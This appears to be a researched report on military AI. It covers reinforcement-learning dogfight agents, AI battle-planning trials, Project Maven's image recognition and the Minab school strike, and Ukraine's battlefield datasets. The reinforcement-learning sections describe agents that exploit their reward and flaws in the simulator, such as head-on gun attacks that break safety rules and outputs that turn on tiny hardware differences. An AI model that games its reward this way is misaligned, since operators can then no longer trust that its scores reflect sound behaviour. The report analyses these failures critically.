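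The National Interest reported in 2016 that electronic warfare officers on the Navy's EA-18G Growler and the Marines' EA-6B Prowler could analyse an unfamiliar signal in flight and improvise a response, though the outcome depended heavily on the officer's skill. Most fighters carry no such specialist.

For those aircraft, the published results give more support to a modest use of machine learning that Fenner asked for in 2024. He wanted software that would pick out unusual signals during a mission and send them to analysts before the aircraft landed, but he had not yet seen a product that could do this. An automatic countermeasure would have to act on a guess, whereas analysts can discard a false alarm or compare the signal with other intelligence.

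## Fighter aircraft and battle planning: learned behaviour that surprises operators

Some military AI systems choose actions, such as how to fly a fighter or which aircraft to send against a target, whereas a radar warning receiver only has to identify a signal. Developers train some of these decision-making systems by reinforcement learning (trial and error toward a reward), usually in a simulator. The system learns whatever scores well there, even if that relies on a flaw in the simulator or breaks a rule that human pilots follow. In 2020, a system trained this way beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, largely through head-on gun attacks that pilots are not allowed to practise in training.

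### How a reward leads to unplanned behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the program being trained is called an agent. At each step it receives the state of the simulation, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and takes an action. The simulator then returns a reward, r. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected value of this sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

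The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The sum has no term for good airmanship, so airmanship matters only if it raises the score.

A small example shows what can go wrong. It uses the scoring rule from DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, as given by Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was within about one degree of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was:

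D = (3000 − d) / 2500

Suppose a designer wants an agent to get behind its opponent, where the opponent cannot shoot back, and rewards the agent for damaging the opponent. The two aircraft start nose to nose, 3,000 feet apart, each flying at 750 feet per second, and one unit of damage destroys an aircraft. The agent can fire immediately or spend 30 seconds getting 2,000 feet behind the opponent. It makes ten decisions a second, and its discount factor, γ, is 0.99.

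| | Head-on pass | Attack from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Time before firing | 0 s | 30 s |
| Time spent firing | 1.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Total damage | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Damage after discounting | about 0.75 | about 0.04 |

The head-on pass does less damage but scores far more, because a reward 30 seconds away is discounted to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its value. The pass exposes the agent to return fire and brings the aircraft within 500 feet of each other at a closing speed of about 1,000 miles per hour. Neither risk directly lowers the reward, so the agent would learn to attack head-on.

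Designers can also reward or penalise other things, which is called reward shaping. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' account of the competition, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that this often encourages behaviour the designers did not intend. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, trained three policies and a fourth that switched between them. One of the three had a penalty for getting too close, but the penalty was meant for pursuit from behind and fell to about one eight-thousandth of its strength when the aircraft were nose to nose. The other two had no such penalty and no reward for being behind the opponent. Pope and colleagues report that these policies "learn to attack from all sides, including head on". An engineer could have predicted this from the reward, but a pilot who had not read it might well be surprised.

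A policy can also depend on details of the simulation that nobody meant to matter. Pope and colleagues found that the same network's outputs differed by about 0.000001 on different graphics processors. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training, but the differences between a real aircraft and its simulation are much larger.

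### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran the trials to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat, and eight teams entered. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and supplied practice opponents, which ranged from one that flew straight and level to one that had learned by playing against earlier versions of itself.

The winner was Falco, an agent from a small company called Heron Systems. Heron trained it for about five weeks, in billions of dogfights against 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. In August 2020, Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4 in the final, then faced Banger, a human pilot identified by his call sign, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's elite weapons instructor course. Falco won all five fights,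 destroying Banger's aircraft in most of them as the two first passed each other.

Air Force training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid gun attacks at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is head-on. The simulator enforced neither rule. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, said both aircraft broke them routinely. But Banger told Aviation Week that years of following the rules had left him uncomfortable with attacks that broke them, and that the AI exploited this.

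The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise. This information is especially valuable in a head-on attack, which lasts only a second or two and needs very accurate aim. A one-degree error in the opponent's estimated position, equal to about 52 feet at a range of 3,000 feet or 17 feet at 1,000 feet, could make the agent miss. The organisers tried to give Banger the same information through a virtual-reality headset, but a person cannot use exact coordinates as a computer does. He also did not experience the physical strain of hard turns, which would probably have made his task harder in a real aircraft.

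Five fights against one pilot are too few to estimate how often Falco would win. Still, DeMay and colleagues reasonably conclude that the best agents could beat expert pilots in the simulator, and they acknowledge that perfect information was unrealistic. The agents lacked experience of sensor errors, safety rules and real flight, and the trials could not show how they would cope with these.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

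DARPA next put AI agents in control of the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. Agents from two research programmes made 12 flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. DARPA's agents fought simulated aircraft with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot could take control. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It did not publish how large those differences were.

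In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a test pilot school officer as saying the aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a late correction could be fatal.

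To move from simulation to flight, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to the U.S. Air Force. The 2020 agent had not been trained to follow safety rules (The Washington Times, 2024). DARPA said the AI broke none of the training rules in the live tests (Flying, *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*). The Air Force and DARPA have not said who won the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the DARPA programme manager, told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely.

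Engineers can also put a separate layer of software between the pilot or agent and the aircraft's controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one for the X-62A based on control barrier functions, a method that limits how quickly an aircraft can approach a boundary. If h is the aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, a simple version of the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the limit, but at only 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. The real system passed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot tried to break the limits. These tests had a human pilot at the controls, so they do not show how the layer would work with a learned agent. The layer also enforces only the limits engineers have written into it, so it could stop an agent from flying into the ground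 but not from choosing a bad tactic.

### Evading a simulated missile

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade surface-to-air missiles. Lockheed Martin announced the results in February 2026. Its engineers trained dozens of agents in simple simulators with randomly varied conditions, much as developers of radar classifiers vary the background in simulated images. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five later flew the X-62A.

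These flights also used a simulated missile. A two-person crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent flew until it evaded the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and then the crew took over again. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told the magazine Aerospace America that the agents mostly did what the crew expected, but that their manoeuvres sometimes did not resemble any evasion technique he knew.

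On one flight, the crew expected a left turn. A pilot would normally bank left and pull the nose towards the turn. The agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which also turned the aircraft left but lifted the crew out of their seats. First Lieutenant James Wang, the flight test engineer in the front seat, described the flight as "extremely nauseating". A drone might use such a turn freely, but in a crewed aircraft it could leave the pilot less able to take over.

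The public accounts do not say whether the turn improved the aircraft's chance of survival. Aerospace America reports that the project did not judge agents by whether they avoided every missile, because some scenarios made escape impossible. The project aimed to find out whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that it did, in more than 100 test points, but gives no measurements. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* calls the evasion successful, but that can only mean success against a simulated missile. A real missile might follow the turn better.

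### Intercepting a live aircraft

Until 2026, tests on the X-62A relied heavily on simulated sensor data. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aircraft still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions beyond air-to-air combat. In April 2026, a test called HAVE HEAT added a real sensor, an infrared pod that detects the heat of other aircraft. An agent used the pod's data to fly the X-62A towards a T-38, a US Air Force training jet.

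*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force statement by Kohler, reports that the agent intercepted the target using live infrared data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Neither reports how many attempts failed, or whether the T-38 target manoeuvred to escape or tried to hide its heat.

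| Test | What stood in for the enemy | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | A US pilot in a simulator | AI won 5–0 |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | No major problems, some differences from simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | A US pilot in an F-16 | No rule violations, score withheld |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | A simulated missile | Skills carried over to flight, success rate not given |
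| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | A US T-38 | 27 intercepts |

HAVE HEAT was an advance because the agent had to use imperfect data from a real sensor. But the later tests differed from the earlier ones in more than difficulty. Success in intercepting a T-38 is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a dogfight with a skilled opponent, and none of the tests included an enemy aircraft or missile.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

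The Air Force has also tested AI that helps staff plan attacks. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software companies and an Air Force team quickly build planning tools and compare them with human crews. The tools propose courses of action, or plans for using particular aircraft, weapons and other resources to achieve a goal. The public accounts do not describe how developers trained the tools, so the tools' mistakes may have had different causes from those of the flying agents.

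In DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, human crews and an AI tool had to choose the best aircraft and weapons to use against given targets. Major General Robert Claude, a senior officer on the project, said the crews produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tool produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the tool's output per minute at 400 times that of the crews.

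Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would block its view, as reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He blamed the two-week development time, which was too short to build in all the checks. Such an error is easy to miss because the aircraft, weapon and target may all look right, and only the weather makes the plan fail.

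The Air Force's published figures were more favourable. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The two accounts are compatible if the human crews also produced many poor plans.

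Checking the plans could still take longer than making them. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours. In practice a staff would look at only a few, so how the software chooses which ones to show them matters a great deal.

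DASH-3, in September 2025, set broader problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

| | Time to produce plans | "Viable and tactically valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Human crews | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best AI tool | under 1 minute | 97% |

The release omits how many plans were scored, who judged them and what made a plan valid. It also gives no validity figure for the other tools, so the best tool's 97% does not show how a typical one would perform.

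Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their usual training. Some participants were fairly junior, and everyone worked with unclassified approximations of military data. The company with the best tool had converted all the briefing material into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to convert incomplete and changing reports. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

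DASH-3 also did not show whether the tools had stopped making the kind of error that Claude described. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A high score under these conditions is weak evidence that a tool would account for cloud between a weapon and its target.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent experiment in which the rules of engagement changed while crews were working. This is a useful test of how people and software adapt, but the article gives no error rates.

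### Telling a new tactic from a mistake

Operators should not reject a plan or manoeuvre just because it is unfamiliar. The training rules that Falco broke exist to prevent accidents between friendly aircraft and would not apply in combat. Banger himself said he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot" against a single enemy. An enemy might also be less prepared for a tactic that no human pilot uses.

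But a high score in the simulator where an agent trained doesn't show that its tactic is sound, because exploiting a flaw in the simulator would also raise the score. Lockheed Martin's agent also attacked head-on, but that adds little evidence because the two companies, though they trained their agents separately, used the same scoring rule and gave the agents the same perfect information.

Engineers could get better evidence by changing the conditions that might have made a tactic work. For Falco's head-on attack, they could add realistic errors to the opponent's position and see how quickly the win rate falls. They could also count a collision as a loss for both sides. For the negative-g turn, they could test the manoeuvre against a missile model that another team had built from different data. Flying the turn showed that the aircraft could perform it, but finding out whether it was worthwhile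 would require a good missile model or a real missile.

Battle plans are harder to check because nobody can carry out most of them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated. Experts can reject a plan that sends an infrared weapon into cloud because they can explain why it would fail. If they reject a plan only because it is unusual, they may be rejecting a good idea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours narrow uses in which operators still have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like. This makes errors easier to catch but gives the software less room to find plans that people would miss.

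Opponents who are free to look for weaknesses can also expose them. When defending in early AlphaDogfight trials, Heron's agents hit the simulator's minimum altitude almost half the time, which counted as a loss. Heron worked on this before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger took Falco down towards that altitude, and Falco stayed above it. Heron could fix the weakness because earlier opponents had exposed it, but an enemy who found one would have good reason to keep it secret until a war.

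## Project Maven and the Minab school strike

The Air Force has tried its fighter agents and planning tools only in tests, but US forces have used Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, in several wars. Maven's image-recognition models have repeatedly done badly in places unlike those in their training data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab, and the attack killed at least 123 children. US forces used Maven's software in that day's strikes, but the reported cause of the school strike was an old database entry that still listed the school as a military site. There is no public evidence that an AI model misread an image of it.

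### From drone video to targeting

By 2017, American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot (*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson, 2026). In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved Maven, a project to have software find objects in the video, and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge.

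The first models reached Somalia by the end of that year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. After a contractor helped them, they found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

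Google built some of the early models but let its contract end in 2019, after thousands of employees protested. By then Cukor had asked other companies for a single map that would show Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. A prototype by the data company Palantir became the Maven Smart System. In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find Russian equipment and pass the locations to Ukrainian forces, up to 267 in one day. US commanders later used it to choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

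The appeal was mainly speed and scale. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped such a unit could eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour about what to strike and what to leave alone. If one person made each decision, 20 people would have 72 seconds for each.

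### The parts of the system

The Maven Smart System combines several kinds of software and data that can fail in different ways, although people often speak of it as one AI that picks targets.

| Part | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition models | Find and name objects in images | Miss or misname an object unlike the training data |
| Target databases | Store what each known site is | Keep an entry after the site has changed |
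| Display and workflow | Put the data on a map and pass targets up for approval | Present an old entry as if it were current |
| Language model | Sorts and ranks information | Repeats an error in its source material |

Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft supplied recognition models. Most of the databases are older than Maven, and other agencies maintain them. Palantir's display combines all of this, drawing on about 179 data feeds by Manson's most recent count. In Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), Manson describes a demonstration in which yellow boxes marked points of interest, such as ships, and blue boxes marked schools, hospitals and friendly forces. The display can mark a school with a blue box only if a model or a record has identified it as a school.

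Accounts differ on the role of the language model, Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Military Times says it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Manson says language models speed up the work around targeting but do not find the targets by computer vision, and The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets. The narrower description is more plausible because the recognition models already found vehicles in images.

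### Accuracy outside the desert

Maven's team at first had access to several years of stored drone video but couldn't use it with current systems. New video came mainly from places where US drones were flying, such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia. Manson told The Wire China that military volunteers labelled it inconsistently, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs much of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

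Maven's models eventually became fairly good in desert conditions, but their accuracy collapsed elsewhere.

| Conditions | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early drone video | More than half of detections wrong |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% |
| Tanks, figure published in 2024 | About 60% (soldiers: 84%) |
| Snow, cloud or a new type of object, figure published in 2024 | As low as 30% |

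In the Philippines, the background was mostly green and the objects were also different. In Ukraine, the models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so analysts could not use them to judge whether a strike had worked. Snow changes how a familiar object looks, whereas wrecked tanks may have been missing from the training data as a class. Some of the drop in performance may have come from the models relying on the background to identify objects, as in the radar experiments, but nobody has published a test of Maven in which only the background changed.

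To fix the problem in Ukraine, the companies retrained their models on new satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Detection scores recovered, though Manson stresses that this took time. Probasco describes a milder case, in which soldiers noticed a model getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to fix it. Both fixes depended on users noticing the problem and developers getting new images, and neither may be possible in the first hours of a war.

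These percentages do not form a trend, because they may measure different things. Developers usually report two measures of a detector:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all objects present

If a set of images contains 100 tanks and the software draws 200 boxes, 90 of them around tanks, it has found 90% of the tanks (its recall), but 45% of its boxes are correct (its precision). The report that most early detections were wrong is about precision. The 2024 figure for correctly identifying tanks sounds more like recall, so comparing the two cannot show how much the software had improved.

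The comparison with soldiers has a similar weakness. Manson says the project struggled to judge its models because it had no baseline for human accuracy. The later figure of 84% for soldiers comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, and public accounts omit how many images the soldiers studied and how long they had. The percentages also don't measure the software's main advantage, its ability to search far more territory than people can and leave them to check what it finds.

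The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer overall figures, and Military Times still cited the 2024 ones after the Minab strike. The models have probably improved since then, as the platform went through more than 50 rounds of changes in its first ten months in Ukraine alone. But Manson's 2026 interview suggests that new settings still cause problems. In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy at sea is still unsatisfactory, and on a drone boat with one camera, a single drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

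### The school and the database

The school in Minab was once part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated it from the rest of the base by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the building had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

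On the morning of 28 February, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. Some parents were on their way when missiles hit the compound. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites a count by Airwars, a London research group, which identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the total at between 157 and 168. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession, but Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself.

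In 2019, seven years before the strike, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which still classified it as a naval facility. A US official told Associated Press that the people preparing targets did not know it was a school.

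The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Several checks could still have caught the error. Intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) with NGA images or data, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by the Oman Observer. Iran's navy had been a lower priority for the DIA than Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed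 its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one.

New images may not have been needed. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, according to The Decoder, which would date them to about 2019, after the new entrances and the play area had appeared. Someone would have had to look at them and ask whether the building was still military, as the analyst had done.

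The military also keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the list was out of date. He said work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme the Pentagon ended in 2025 had called for mapping where civilians were in real time.

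Former staff have some stake in the view that cutting their offices led to deaths, but their argument is reasonable, since mapping civilians around a target is a direct way to find a school. The cuts cannot be the whole explanation, though, because by 2025 the site had been a school for about nine years and the analyst's note had been in the wrong system for six. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

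### What the US government has acknowledged

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In March, two US officials said a military investigation had preliminarily found that US forces attacked the school, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In late June, President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

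Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon still had not released them in late November. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained its actions within a month.

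The public account of the cause therefore depends on officials, most of them anonymous, and on evidence outsiders could gather. The evidence for an outdated record is fairly strong, because several news organisations reported it and satellite images show that the building had changed. Much less is known about AI's role. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but they have not published their answer.

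### An old record and an unfamiliar object

The Minab strike is weak evidence that military AI fails because of its training data, since nothing in the public accounts suggests that a gap in that data led a recognition model to misread the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missile was almost certainly aimed at supplied coordinates. He had no inside knowledge, but his view fits reports that Central Command created the coordinates using outdated DIA intelligence. If he is right, even a perfect tank detector would not have prevented the strike.

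An outdated record, which is a different kind of gap in the data, did matter. The United States had once known what the building was, but the record stayed the same after the building changed. A recognition model trained before an enemy repaints its vehicles can go wrong for a similar reason, but a database entry can be corrected with one edit and no retraining, and everyone who uses the database then gets the right answer.

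The usual warning signs would differ as well. Unfamiliar-input detection might have found nothing odd in images of the school, but a check on the record could use the date when someone last verified it. Suppose one military site in 200 passes to civilian use each year, and nobody updates the records. The chance that a record is wrong after t years is then:

1 − 0.995ᵗ

| Years since the last check | Chance that a record is wrong | Wrong records among 1,000 targets |
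|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 95 |

The rate of change is invented, but the number of targets is realistic. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. At that pace, an error rate that would cause occasional mistakes in a small campaign could cause dozens in a day.

Speed may also have contributed by leaving people too little time to check targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, which makes mistakes inevitable. This is a serious concern when the target is a missile launcher that may drive away, but it explains less about a building that had stood in the same place for years, because analysts could have checked it long before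 the war. Faster software could still have contributed by producing more targets than the available staff could vet, but no published evidence shows how long anyone spent checking the school.

Some of the staff may also have relied too much on the display, as the Patriot crews did on their computer. One officer who used Maven described agreeing with its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus takes the remark from Manson's book, which covers earlier operations, so it shows how people can use the system but is not evidence of what they did at Minab. O'Connor notes that media reports have attributed the strike partly to over-reliance on AI. The unreleased investigation could settle whether over-reliance played a part if it records what the screen showed and who approved the target.

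Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. That may well be true, but software can work as designed and still help people attack a school if it displays a target without checking it against other intelligence on the site. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up these errors if it simply copied existing military tasks. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

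People were making fatal targeting mistakes long before Maven. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US military also carried out the 2021 Kabul strike without Maven. One member of the Maven team claimed that AI would have saved the Kabul victims if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. That claim is untestable, and it assumes that better recognition would have been enough. At Minab, an analyst had recognised the change, but the information did not reach the people choosing targets.

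Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in more images and public information than analysts can. The point about public information is convincing, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings and a language model with internet access could probably have found it. I am less certain about images, because Maven's published accuracy figures are for tanks and other military objects, not schools, and a school in a former military building might be hard to recognise from above. An image model would need examples of such conversions to learn that a new wall and a play area matter.

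### Changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes suggest Maven lacked such checks in February or performed them poorly.

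Even an imperfect software check could save analysts a lot of work. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 targets with ten-year-old records, 49 are wrong. Suppose the software flags 90% of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag about 92 records, 44 of them wrong. At half an hour each, analysts could review the flagged records in 46 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. The software would still miss about five errors, so the records would need regular checking too. The military has not published the real rates for its new software.

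Public information is also an imperfect safeguard. Many places have no website, and an enemy could label a base as a school on a public map. A false label would do limited harm if it only prompted an analyst to review the target, but it would be a serious problem if software removed the target automatically. Pentagon officials say Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own.

Maven also cannot correct the official databases by itself. This restriction is sensible, because a mistaken model could otherwise spread its errors to every user of those databases. But when Maven flags an outdated entry, somebody has to change the original record. In 2019, an analyst found the error at Minab, but nobody corrected the record.

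## Ukraine: training on data from a war in progress

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has collected millions of labelled images of enemy weapons in combat, which no army can do before a war. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that software trained on these images detects about 70% of enemy targets in drone video. But the images become less useful quickly because the front moves and both sides keep changing their equipment. They also show mostly Russian equipment on Ukrainian land, so they would be less useful in a different war.

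### From road cameras to drone video

In early 2022, as Russian columns drove across much of Ukraine, volunteers gathered footage from fixed cameras along the main roads, labelled the vehicles and trained models to recognise them. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that these models soon became less useful. After Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, few of their vehicles drove freely past the cameras. The team switched to drone video, in which vehicles appeared at many angles, sizes and resolutions.

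The volunteers later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, which works on DELTA, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map of the battlefield. Drones stream live video into DELTA, where several operators can watch the same stream and log tanks, artillery strikes and destroyed vehicles.

In 2022, no product on the market could classify Russian equipment in drone footage, so people had to label the footage first. The ministry had too few staff for this and relied partly on volunteers and private companies. The Avengers team wrote rules to keep the labels consistent, covering details such as resolution and season. It also set aside images for testing. If a model has learned to detect a certain tank, the test images show that tank in other colours, in camouflage, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. This test is much harder than the standard one for radar images, but it can include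 only disguises that Ukrainians have already seen and recognised.

The team found that small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. A drone maker can therefore ask for footage that matches its own drone's camera and usual altitude. This should reduce errors caused by a change of sensor, like those in the US Air Force's missile-finding program.

A second collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, covers targets in the air. The ministry and the American company Palantir launched it in January 2026 (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*). It holds ordinary and heat-sensing images of Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers, and was first meant to help interceptor drones find and destroy them autonomously. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir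 AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported that only Ukrainian companies could use the collection at first because the data was so sensitive. By June, more than 100 were using it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

### How much five million frames can teach

The main collection, on a platform called Avengers Labs, contains about 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. It is less varied than its size suggests. At 30 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would last only 46 hours.

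The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. If there were 50,000 flights, each would supply 100 frames on average. Those 100 frames would mostly show the same few vehicles on the same ground in the same weather, so a model would learn far less from them than from 100 frames taken on different flights.

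If each flight counted as one example, the square-root rule would make the limit on the gap between training error and error on new data √100, or ten, times as large as it would be with 5 million independent frames. The true limit is probably between the two, since a moving drone sees a vehicle from several sides.

Labelling also limits the collection more than filming does. Hale (2026) reports in *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. At 30 frames a second, that would be 54 billion frames, more than 10,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has labelled.

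### Who may use the data

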